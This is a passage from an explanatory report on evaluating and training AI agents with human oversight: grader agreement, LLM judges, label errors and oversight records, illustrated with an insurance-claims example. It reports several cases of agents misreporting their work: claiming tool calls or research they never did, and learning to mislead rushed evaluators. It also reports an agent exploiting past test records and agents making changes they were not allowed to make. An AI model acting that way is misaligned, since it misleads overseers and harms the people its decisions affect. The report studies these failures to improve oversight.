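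*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) instead mixed turns by the student and a stronger model, and had the stronger model label every turn. The resulting agents solved 27.3% and 29.8% of problems at two model sizes, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best alternative training method tested. In both studies the expert was another model, which can label thousands of steps cheaply and without fatigue. The results support training on situations the learner itself encounters, but they don't show that human corrections would work as well.

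### Learning from preferences and edits

People can often tell which of two outputs is better even when they couldn't write a good one themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such comparisons to train a reward model that scores outputs, then train the agent to produce outputs that score highly.

The standard method assumes that the probability of a person preferring output A to output B depends on the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B). The loss for one comparison is

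−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose a reviewer compares two letters to a claimant, and the reward model scores the preferred letter 1.5 and the other 1.0. The difference is 0.5, so the model gives the reviewer's choice a probability of about 62%, and the loss is 0.47. If the reviewer had chosen the other letter, the loss would be 0.97. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen letter's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it.

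A comparison also doesn't show whether either letter is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach a preference for a certain format but not subtle truthfulness.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early and influential study, asked people to compare short video clips of a system's behaviour and allowed for careless answers by assuming that 10% were random. This assumption limits the influence of any single mistake, but can't correct a mistake that most reviewers share. If reviewers consistently prefer confidently worded letters, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly.

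Edits can supply comparisons without extra work. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) note that one edit gives developers a corrected example to imitate, a preference for the new version over the old, and an edit cost based on how much the user changed. They tested the first two with a language model simulating the user, and no single method was best in every setting. For summaries, combining imitation and preferences cut the average edit cost from 0.95 to 0.21 when the edits reflected all the user's preferences, and from 0.94 to 0.36 when they reflected only some. For emails where the edits reflected only some preferences, the combination hardly helped, but using preferences alone cut the average edit cost from 0.49 to 0.34.

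Misra and colleagues expect users' edits to be reasonably good because users need the result themselves. But if a user sends a draft without reading it, the lack of edits also looks like a perfect score for the agent.

### Choosing which cases to label

Active learning saves the expert's time by sending them only the cases that should teach the model most, usually those it is least certain about. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) calls on the expert in situations that are new or risky, within a limit on how often it can do so.

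For the example agent, labels from the riskiest 1,000 cases would include six times as many errors to learn from as 1,000 labels from the whole month. But an agent trained only on risky claims might become too suspicious of ordinary ones, unless developers weight the two groups as an auditor would. The expert may never see errors that the agent is confident about, so some labels should come from randomly chosen cases.

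### What an agent learns from imperfect labels

The methods so far assume that the person's answer is usually right. When reviewers check the example agent's riskiest 1,000 cases, they approve 858 decisions, of which 54 (6.3%) are wrong, and overturn about 142, of which 16 (about 11%) were right.

If developers treat every approval and correction as the right answer, about 70 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, compared with 180 of the agent's own decisions on the same cases. But if reviewers checked all 10,000 cases, their labels would contain more errors than the agent's decisions.

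What the agent learns from the 70 wrong labels depends on why the reviewers made those mistakes. If they missed errors at random because they were briefly distracted, they would still have corrected about 70% of the errors of each type. With enough similar cases, the agent could learn the right answer from the majority of the labels.

If the reviewers always notice a missing signature but never a forged invoice, every forged invoice in the data is labeled "approved". More data of the same kind would only increase the agent's confidence in paying these claims.

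In the extreme case, all the reviewers' mistakes are consistent and the agent learns to reproduce their labels exactly. On a similar set of 1,000 claims the next month, the agent would make 70 errors instead of 180. The same reviewers would agree with all 1,000 decisions, including the 70 wrong ones, so the approval rate would rise from 86% to 100%. The insurer could save 100 hours of review, but claimants would receive as many wrong decisions as before, because the reviewers had already been reducing the errors from 180 to 70.

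### The approval feedback loop

Training can also make an agent's errors harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that begins when a tired overseer approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Later plans are then easier to approve and harder to check, so approvals become less informative. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers train for approval and approval differs from a correct, well-examined decision.

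*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) supports part of this argument. In its experiment, people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people that it was right but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

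The time limits are similar to the 6 minutes that the example agent's reviewers need, so the result is worrying for anyone who trains on quick approvals. But the experiment used 2024 models answering set problems, so the effect on current agents could be larger or smaller. It also didn't test the other part of the loop, in which overseers become less careful as the outputs become smoother, so Mitchell and colleagues' full loop remains a plausible hypothesis.

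### Getting better labels

A second reviewer can label the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's answer or the agent's decision, and an expert can settle their disagreements. Suppose the second reviewer is as accurate as the first, the two make mistakes independently, and the expert is always right. The reviewers would then disagree on about 108 of the riskiest 1,000 cases, and settling those would reduce the number of wrong labels from 70 to about 17. At 6 minutes a case, the second labels would take another 100 hours and the expert's review about 11.

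An insurer that can't afford to have an expert check all 1,000 decisions could start with the 142 that reviewers overturned. The expert would find 16 wrong labels in about 14 hours, whereas checking the 858 approvals would take 86 hours and find 54. The insurer should still check a random sample of the approvals, because they contain the errors that reviewers miss. The sample would show whether those errors follow a pattern.

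If both reviewers overlook forged invoices, they will agree on the wrong answer and the case will never reach the expert. The insurer then needs other evidence, such as a call to the repair firm or a later fraud investigation. Mitchell and colleagues accept preference-based training as part of oversight only if someone audits approvals against independent measures of oversight quality.

The insurer should also keep compliance decisions separate from quality labels. A reviewer may approve a payment because it is within the agent's limit and the required documents are present, without judging whether the amount is right. She may also block a valid claim because a signature is missing. If developers treat these decisions as quality labels, the agent may learn to overpay and to refuse valid claims.

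Developers can prevent this by using the review screen to ask separately whether the action may go ahead and whether it is the right decision on the evidence in the file. Reviewers should be able to answer "don't know" to the second question or leave it blank, and developers should leave those cases out of the training data. The 2017 preference study similarly excluded pairs of clips that people said they couldn't compare.

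## Using people to evaluate an agent

After developers retrain the example agent on its reviewers' corrections, the insurer needs to know whether the agent's decisions have improved. To find out, people have to judge samples of its work from before and after retraining against a stated standard. The approval rate is not a reliable measure of improvement, because it also rises when the agent learns to repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

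### The evaluation cycle

Software can help with every step of an evaluation cycle, but people have to decide what counts as a failure.

1. Someone who isn't responsible for the agent's results decides which decisions to evaluate, and software draws a random sample of complete records. Each record includes the claim file, every tool call and its result, and the final state of the insurer's systems. The agent's own account isn't enough. In one of the tests in *ProofAgent Harness*, a medical triage agent said it had escalated a case and added a clinical note, but had made neither tool call. The record should also preserve the agent's decision as it stood before any reviewer changed it, because how well reviewers catch errors needs a separate test.
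2. Claims experts read the records and describe each failure in their own words. A language model can point out suspicious passages, but it takes someone who knows the business to notice that a refusal cites a clause the insurer no longer uses.
3. The experts group the failures. A language model can propose groups, and the experts check whether the failures in each group need the same repair. Two wrong refusals may look alike even though the agent misread the policy in one case and never opened it in the other.
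4. The experts write a rubric, a list of questions with rules for answering them. "Did the agent handle the claim well?" is too vague, but two graders could give the same answer to "Does the payment leave out every item that the policy excludes?" A language model can write the first draft. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had one draft the task descriptions and rubrics for 15 research problems, and scientists then made 112 edits.
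5. Two people grade a new set of records without seeing each other's verdicts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide based on the company's own practice, recommends test tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict.
6. The graders discuss their disagreements, settle each one with a written reason, and keep their original verdicts. This can be a lot of work. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two people answer three questions about each of 120 customer-service conversations, and they disagreed on at least one question in 62 of them.
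7. Developers calibrate an automated grader against the human verdicts. They adjust its instructions using some of the verdicts and test it on others. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used 30 items for each purpose, and its annotators labelled the test items only after the researchers had fixed the instructions.
8. Developers fix the agent, for example with a rule or by retraining it. Coding agents can do much of this work, but people should choose which failure to fix first, because the most frequent one may not be the most harmful.
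9. Software runs the old and new versions on held-out cases, which nobody has used to design the fix. It should run each case several times, because an agent can pass once and fail the next time. As Anthropic points out, an agent with a 75% chance of passing each attempt has only a 42% chance of passing three in a row. People then read the cases in which the verdict changed.
10. After release, software draws a new sample at regular intervals. The automated grader can grade all of it while people grade a part, using the same arithmetic as an auditor to decide how many records they need. Reports from users can't replace this sample because, as Anthropic notes, few users send them and those who do mostly report severe problems.

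### Measuring agreement between graders

Suppose two graders apply the rubric to the same 100 records. Both pass 70, both fail 10, and each passes 10 that the other fails. They agree on 80% of the records, only 12 percentage points more than expected by chance. Each grader passes 80 records, and two people who passed 80% of records at random would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 for passes plus 0.2 × 0.2 for failures).

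Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value is low here because the graders rarely agree on failures. Of the 30 records that at least one grader failed, both failed only 10.

Suppose the insurer announces that a fix raised the agent's pass rate from 80% to 82%, a gain of two records out of 100. Depending on how the 20 disagreements are settled, the earlier pass rate could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, so a slightly stricter or more lenient grader could easily erase or create the gain.

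Unreliable grading also makes real improvements harder to detect. If the graders make mistakes independently and the true pass rate is also 80%, a real gain of two points will appear as only about 1.2 points on average (2 × √0.375). Even with perfect graders, the insurer would need about 6,000 records per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 82%. With one of these graders, it would need about 16,000, which is more than the example agent decides in a month.

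The insurer can reduce these numbers by running both versions on the same cases and comparing the results case by case. It should also clarify the rubric before it pays for more grading. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, because early changes to an agent often have large effects. A set that small can show that a fix stopped the agent paying for excluded items, but it can't show a two-point improvement.

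Kappa becomes unstable when failures are rare. Suppose two graders check the same 100 decisions by the example agent and each finds three errors, but only one error in common. They agree on 96 decisions, and kappa is about 0.31. With two errors in common, kappa would be about 0.66. Evaluators should therefore include additional risky claims when they test agreement, and report how many records both graders failed.

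A clearer rubric doesn't always raise kappa either. Im's graders initially agreed on 65% of conversations when judging whether the agent had followed company policy. After they clarified the criterion and regraded that question, agreement rose to 74%. But both graders had become more willing to pass conversations, which raised chance agreement, and kappa was still only 0.31. Their kappa was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the task correctly. An insurer with similar graders could trust their verdicts on correct handling more than those on policy compliance.

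### How well automated graders match experts

Many evaluations use a language model, often called an LLM judge, as the automated grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported how often judges agreed with experts. The rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. These are raw rates, so part of the agreement may be chance. They also depend on what counts as agreement. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

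Other choices can make a judge look better. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 but counts ambiguous cases as agreement. In *RECITE* (2026), a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials, the judge's kappa was 0.69 for scores from 0 to 4, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, but 0.29 for pass or fail. An insurer deciding whether to release an agent should pay more attention to pass-or-fail results.

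An average can also hide a criterion on which the judge does badly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used the majority vote of three models to judge chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The kappa between this vote and the human consensus was 0.74 overall, but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 on individual criteria.

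An automated judge shouldn't have to agree with experts more than experts agree with one another. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), which compared grades for machine-written research surveys, the average kappa was 0.65 between the judge and an expert and 0.70 between two experts. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning, applies this standard explicitly by testing whether the judge deviates from human graders about as much as they deviate from each other.

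*ShellBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday tasks and uses GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, as the judge. The judge answered narrow questions about each piece of work, and its answers matched the human consensus 89.9% of the time (kappa 0.75). It passed 12 of the 76 items that people failed. *ShellBench* cautions that this agreement doesn't establish how accurately the judge grades whole tasks. If a task depended on 10 such answers and each had an independent 90% chance of being right, all 10 would be right only 35% of the time.

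Im found much worse results on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. The judge read 2,160 conversations and the agents' tool calls, then passed or failed each conversation as a whole. When it graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But the benchmark's own scoring compares the final state of the database with the correct one, and the judge agreed with that scoring only 56.2% of the time.

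Im's human graders showed that the judge mostly erred by being too lenient. When the results are weighted to represent all the conversations, the judge passed work that people had failed in 39.9% of cases and failed work that people had passed in 1.8%. The graders also identified 11 conversations in which the agent made a change that the task didn't allow, such as cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11, even after Im gave it the company's policy.

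The main judge was a small, older model, GPT-4.1 mini, but the strongest model Im tried also passed 6 of the 11. When given the policy, that model caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A simple program with no language model caught all 11 by comparing whether a task called for a change with whether one had occurred. Someone has to specify which requests call for a change, though, and the program can't check whether the agent made the right one. An insurer could use code to check that a payment matches the approved amount, a language model to judge whether the letter explains the decision clearly, and people to check samples of both.

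*ShellBench* and Im's study used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show why one judge did so much better. Narrow questions may explain part of the difference. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, finds that a rubric written for the specific task improves agreement between automated and human grades more than anything else. It also warns that automated judges favour long answers and may follow instructions hidden in the work they grade.

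Adding more judges may not help if they share a bias. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two model judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every aspect of literature reviews, even aspects where they agreed poorly with experts. The study suggests that both may reward fluent, well-formatted text without checking whether the cited literature supports it.

### Four ways to use people

| Design | What people do | What it is good for | Main weakness |
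|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Read records and apply the rubric | Work that needs expert judgement | Slow, and graders disagree |
| Experts who only set the criteria | Define goals, risks and scoring rules before automated tests begin | Checking known risks again after every change | Nobody may notice failures that the criteria leave out |
| Simulated users | Write the tasks and policies, while a language model plays the customer | Running many long conversations cheaply | The model may not behave like a real customer |
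| Human baseline | Do the same tasks as the agent | Showing how hard the tasks are | The result depends on the people's skill, time and information |

*ProofAgent Harness* follows the second design with its "human-on-the-bridge". Once the expert has finished, the software pressures an agent for 25 turns, for example by claiming false authority. Three automated jurors, described as rigorous, lenient and contrarian, then score the whole conversation. If their scores differ too much, they vote again.

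The harness calculates confidence in a score from how closely the jurors agree. But the jurors normally run on one model with different instructions, so they could all make the same mistake. The paper compares a small model running the harness with large ones, and in seven of eight comparisons their overall scores differed by at most 0.4 points on a 10-point scale. In the eighth, the small model gave a customer-support agent 9.0 and the large one gave it 6.6. These comparisons don't show whether the scores match those of human experts. The paper's author also works for the company that maintains the harness. Until someone checks the scores against experts' scores, an insurer could use the harness to find failures for experts to read, but shouldn't rely on it to approve a release.

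Some evaluations use simulated users to talk to the agent. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer with a set of instructions, and the agent has to help the customer while following company policy. In its successor, τ²-bench, the simulated customer can also act on the system it shares with the agent. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the simulated user broke the rules for its role in nearly a quarter of successful runs. A simulated customer who volunteers the right details too early could let a weak agent pass.

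Simulated users may also be too cooperative, a tendency that *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) cites evidence that agents' success rates differ between simulated and real users. To measure this difference, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people and kept the agent and scoring the same. An insurer could run the same comparison with a few dozen people before relying on thousands of simulated claimants, who may never be as confused or upset as real ones.

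A human baseline helps interpret an agent's score. The example agent's 3% error rate would look good if experienced handlers got 5% of the same claims wrong, and poor if they got 1% wrong. The comparison is fair only if the handlers have the same files as the agent and a realistic amount of time. A baseline doesn't replace grading, because someone still has to decide which of the handlers' answers are right.

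### When the original researchers are the judges

An agent's work is hardest to grade when nobody has a correct answer to compare it with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used graders who had already spent months on the same question as the agent. They took research questions from two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as conference reviewers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing resources for experiments.

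The agents did all the engineering without human help, including fixing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly justified data and experiments, unsupported conclusions, and dense writing. Kirgis and colleagues saw many of the same failures when they repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol.

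Automated reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were working, but listed the most serious ones among many minor points. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents' own automated reviewer never accepted a draft, but mostly returned "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear rejection. Because both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether that reviewer would have recognised a good one.

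The experts' verdicts are more informative than a typical conference decision. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. But the experts knew an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also co-authors of the study, which covered only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limits and released the reviews for others to check.

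Lee and colleagues tested newer models on more problems. Ten scientists proposed follow-ups to 15 papers and set the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, and an automated judge found that none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition. The judge failed 114 of them for integrity, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra did best on integrity, with 11 of its 15 papers passing.

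To check the judge, Lee and colleagues asked each scientist to criticise three agent-written papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' judgements on whether a paper had achieved its goal. Among the other criticisms that its rubric covered, the judge matched 83% of those about major weaknesses and 64% of those about scientific quality. It did best on whether papers had achieved their goals, which its rubric was written to assess. Because the check started from the scientists' criticisms, it doesn't show how often the judge would criticise good work.

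Together, the two studies suggest that experts and an automated judge can sensibly share the evaluation of open-ended work. Experts set minimum conditions, the judge checks every submission against them, and the experts then read the submissions that pass to decide whether they are good.

### How evaluations mislead

Graders often discover what they care about only by reading the agent's work. They may start by failing every conversation in which the agent makes a mistake, then decide to forgive mistakes that it corrects. Im's graders made a similar change and then passed more conversations. If an insurer graded the old version of its agent under the stricter rubric and the new version under the more lenient one, the agent would seem to improve even if its work were identical. Refining the rubric is still worthwhile, but graders then need to apply the new rubric to every record in the comparison.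 Im's graders did this for the question they had changed.

People who wrote a fix shouldn't grade its effect, because they will look for the improvement they intended and may overlook new errors elsewhere. Knowing which version is new can also sway independent graders. The insurer should remove version labels and shuffle the outputs, as Lee and colleagues did with their papers.

An agent can also score well because developers accidentally trained it on a held-out claim or because it found the answer in its stored notes. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts. Kirgis and colleagues avoided a similar problem by using unpublished questions, and an insurer can use claims that arrived after training ended.

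Held-out cases also become a less reliable test when developers use them repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose developers try 20 versions on the same 100 cases, and every version has a true pass rate of 80%. If the versions fail on unrelated cases, the best one will score about 87% by luck. The developers should test that version on new cases before reporting its score.

Low scores can be misleading too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computational research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%. The new set-up may account for some of the gain. If nobody had read the records, developers might have tried to fix an agent that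 was already giving correct answers.

Rubrics that reward fluent reports are especially risky for agents, because an agent usually describes its own work. Im's judge passed one improper cancellation where the conversation ended politely. A claims rubric that scores the agent's letter for clarity and courtesy would have the same weakness. The insurer should have the grader check the bank record before reading the letter, and fail the case if the payment is wrong, however well the agent explains it.

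## Recording human involvement so that it can be evaluated

The bank's records show whether the example agent paid the right amount. The insurer often has no comparable record of what its reviewers contributed, because its software saves little more than a button click.

Public records of government AI have a similar gap. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares three annual lists of the AI systems that US federal agencies use or plan to use. The 2024 list included a question about whether each system could act without direct human involvement, and agencies answered "no" for more than 60% of entries. The 2025 list did not include the question. In 2024, the entry for one Veterans Affairs tool compared it to a radiology resident whose draft reports are reviewed by a senior radiologist. The 2025 entry states that the tool "always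 requires human in the loop". Neither entry includes how often the radiologist finds a mistake in the tool's work.

These entries are the agencies' own public accounts, so a poor entry may describe a well-overseen system. But an organisation that has recorded only that a person was involved can't later evaluate that person's effect.

### What each job leaves behind

At an approval gate, the software has to save the reviewer's decision before it can continue, but it can discard the context the reviewer saw. The other human jobs also leave only partial evidence.

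| Job | What it usually leaves | What that evidence can't show | What to save as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or stop | A click, with a time and perhaps a name | Whether the reviewer read the file or decided correctly | The proposal, the information on the screen and the later outcome |
| Audit | Findings and a list of repairs | What the auditor missed, and whether the repairs reduced errors | Every case examined, including those without faults, and a new sample after the repair |
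| Guide | Often only the changed output | What the agent would have produced alone | The earlier draft, the person's messages and the agent's state before each intervention |
| Teach | Labels or corrected examples | Whether the labels are right, and whether they improved the agent | Who labelled each case, whether they saw the agent's answer first, and results before and after training |
| Evaluate | Scores | Whether another grader would agree, and whether anyone acted on the score | Each grader's original verdict, the version of the rubric and the decision that followed |

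Guidance usually leaves the weakest evidence of human involvement. If only the analyst's finished report is kept, nobody can tell that the agent wrongly dropped the withdrawn claims or that she restored them.

### What an override rate can't reveal

Approval data are plentiful but easy to misread. Reviewers overturn about 142 of the example agent's riskiest 1,000 decisions, or 14%. Under the assumptions used throughout, the agent is wrong in 18% of these cases, 1.3% of the other 9,000 and 3% of all cases. Someone who knew only the 14% figure might mistake it for the agent's error rate.

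The override rate combines the agent's error rate (p), the share of errors that reviewers catch (h) and the share of correct decisions that they overturn (f):

override rate = p·h + (1 − p)·f.

For the risky cases, this is 0.18 × 0.70 + 0.82 × 0.02, or 14.2%. One equation can't determine three unknowns, so very different situations would produce the same log of 142 overturned decisions in 1,000:

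| Situation | Agent's error rate | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example agent as assumed | 18% | 70% | 2% | 180 | 70 |
| Perfect reviewers | 14.2% | 100% | 0% | 142 | 0 |
| A worse agent and weaker reviewers | 30% | 43% | 2% | 300 | 186 |
| A better agent and overzealous reviewers | 5% | 50% | 12.4% | 50 | 142 |
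| Reviewers who overturn decisions at random | 18% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 180 | 271 |

A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If it fell from 14% to 10%, the agent's error rate might have dropped from 18% to 12%, or the agent might be no better and tired reviewers might now catch 46% of its errors instead of 70%. The rate also doesn't cover the 9,000 cases that nobody reviewed.

### Recovering the missing rates

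The insurer can separate these quantities by having other people decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the agent's decision or the first reviewer's. These people also make mistakes, which matters most where errors are rare. Suppose someone who catches 70% of errors and disputes 2% of correct decisions checks 600 of the unreviewed claims. She would dispute about 17 decisions, of which only about 6 would be wrong. Her dispute rate of 2.9% would be more than twice the true error rate.

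The insurer should therefore use two independent reviewers and an expert for these 600 claims, as it would for training labels. If the expert is always right and settles every claim where either reviewer disagrees with the agent, they will find about 7 of the 8 errors, which gives an error rate of 1.2%.

The risky claims already have one reviewer, so a random sample of 200 needs only one more. Suppose the expert confirms that the first reviewers and the second reviewer each rightly overturned 25 decisions, 18 of them the same. The first reviewers therefore caught 18 of the 25 errors that the second reviewer found, or 72%. If they also caught 72% of all the errors, their 25 correct changes imply that the sample contains about 35 errors, and the agent's error rate on risky claims is about 17%. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by counting how many animals from a first catch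 turn up in a second. The expert also rejects 3 of the first reviewers' changes, so these reviewers overturn about 2% of the agent's correct decisions.

Weighting the two groups by their share of the caseload gives 0.1 × 17% + 0.9 × 1.2%, or about 2.8% overall. These estimates are close to the assumed figures but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the unreviewed claims runs from about 0.5% to 2.4%, so the 9,000 could contain anywhere from about 40 to 220 errors. The extra reviews take 140 hours, not counting the expert's time. The insurer could spread them over a year at about 12 hours a month, as long as it didn't change the agent much in the meantime.

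The method fails if both reviewers overlook the same errors. Suppose 8 of the 36 errors in the risky sample are forged invoices that neither reviewer can spot, and each reviewer catches 25 of the other 28. Both would catch about 22 of the same errors, so the insurer would estimate 28 errors and a catch rate of 88%, when the true figures are 36 and 69%. The insurer might detect this gap by planting forged invoices in the sample.

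### What would have happened without the person

To know what the reviewer contributed, the insurer must also know what would have happened without her. For approvals, the saved proposal shows much of this. In the flood claim, the agent proposed €4,200 and the reviewer allowed €2,400, so the insurer can have someone judge both amounts against the policy.

Outcomes are harder to compare because the insurer does not see some of them after refusing a claim. An investigation may expose a fraudulent claim that the insurer paid, but if a reviewer wrongly refuses an honest claim, the insurer may not learn of the mistake unless the claimant appeals.

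An agent that receives guidance might have corrected itself without it, so comparing the first draft with the final one isn't enough. The insurer could save the agent's state before each intervention and later rerun a sample of tasks from that point without the person's input. It would have to use a copy of the system and rerun each task several times, because the results vary. If the coding agent restored the withdrawn claims by itself in 6 of 10 reruns, the analyst's correction would have mattered less than her report suggests.

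Research on people working with AI often makes a different comparison, between people working alone and people working with the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of such experiments, requires each paper to report performance in both conditions, but includes the AI's performance alone only where papers report it. The two required measurements are enough to find out whether the AI improves people's decisions. Finding out whether people improve the AI's decisions also requires the AI's performance alone. Suppose claims handlers make 100 errors in 1,000 cases when they work alone and 70 when they work with an agent. The agent has helped them, but if it makes only 60 errors alone, the insurer would make fewer errors without the handlers.

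Rerunning tasks and judging saved proposals are substitutes for a trial that randomly assigns cases to review or no review. Both are possible only if someone saved the right information.

### A minimum record

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, treats a human decision as evidence. Its record includes the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. To judge the reviewer's effect, the insurer also needs the items in the table, which are filled in with invented entries for the flood claim.

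| Item | Entry for the flood claim | Can anyone reconstruct it later? |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | The request as displayed, including the recent change of bank account | No, unless the insurer kept every version of the screen and the file |
| Proposed action | Pay €4,200 to the new account, with the versions of the agent and its rules | Only from a saved tool call, because the agent may propose something else if rerun |
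| Time spent | 7 minutes | No |
| What else she consulted | The repair invoice, the policy wording and the claimant by phone | Partly, from access logs and phone records |
| Decision and reason | Pay €2,400, because the policy doesn't cover the oven | The decision, usually; the reason, not reliably |
| Whether intervention was still possible | Yes: the software was holding the payment | Sometimes, from the times in the bank's and the insurer's logs |
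| Later outcome | No appeal after three months, and a second reviewer agreed | Yes, and the insurer can only add it later |

In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, posted on a European Commission discussion site, Phiri (2026) asked whether, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, organisations could show what the clinician had seen. Another contributor, Royce Priem, replied that this information exists only at the moment of the decision, as does information about whether intervention was possible. These are personal opinions on a forum, but Priem is right about what the clinician saw. He is too pessimistic about intervention, because the insurer can compare the time of the reviewer's click with the time the bank received its instruction.

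Reviewers also need to write down their reasons when they decide, since a reviewer who explains herself months later may choose a reason that fits how the claim turned out. However, people fill compulsory boxes with stock phrases. For example, US agencies had to justify listing certain systems as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", and Das and colleagues found that all 32 Justice Department entries in this category used the same sentence. The insurer could ask for reasons only for decisions that a reviewer changes and for a random 100 of the approvals. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 2 hours a month, compared with more than 8 for all 1,000 decisions.

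*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that even tamper-evident logs are often not enough to answer questions about oversight, because they don't record how events relate to one another. It predicts that logging more events without those relations will help less and less, though this still needs testing. The insurer should at least store the same case number with the exact proposal, the version of the file, the approval, the bank payment and any appeal.

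*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight: causal power over the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. A complete record would cover the first two fairly well, but it would contain little evidence of the last two, such as whether the reviewer was exhausted or cared more about clearing her queue than about getting the claim right.

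### The Dagstuhl template

The minimum record covers one decision at a time. An organisation also needs a description of the arrangement as a whole, so that people can see what is supposed to happen and who is responsible. The template by Gaube and colleagues provides this in three parts:

1. The task: its goals and risks, the AI system and its known failures, the people who use it, and the organisation's rules.
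2. The oversight: its purpose and measurable results, any supporting software, the overseers' skills and authority, and how they report problems.
3. The process: what overseers monitor and how often, how they assess risk, how they decide and record their reasons, and how they intervene.

An organisation fills in the second and third parts for each relevant layer of oversight: real-time, systemic and compliance.

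In the hiring example, an AI system transcribes applicants' recorded video interviews and rates their suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their ratings. A hiring manager checks individual applicants using a tool that warns of transcription errors. A technician watches for shifts between groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair.

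The completed template contains warning signs besides the risk that two designated overseers would each rely on the other. The hiring manager is responsible for both finishing the task quickly and providing real-time oversight, and one of the listed risks is that problems will go undetected because there are many applicants and limited time. The instructions leave intervention to the overseers' discretion, so two managers could treat the same transcription error differently.

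The hiring example also omits the measurable results of oversight, which the template calls for. For the hiring task itself, it lists time to hire and the later job performance of those hired. Neither measure would show whether the company rejected a suitable applicant because of a bad transcript. To find such mistakes, trained interviewers could assess a random sample of low-rated applicants without seeing their ratings.

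The air traffic control example goes further by including a section on evaluation, with the number and severity of safety incidents as the main measure. Its systems also log every action controllers take, including their voice communications. Gaube and colleagues let different teams complete the examples in their own way and don't require every field, so the gap in the hiring example doesn't breach the method. But an organisation can therefore complete the template without planning how to measure whether its overseers help.

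### What published work reports

No published review seems to have counted how many AI systems with a described human role also measure that person's effect, although one may exist in medical research. Zhu and Cai state that the design of their review of agents doesn't support such counts.

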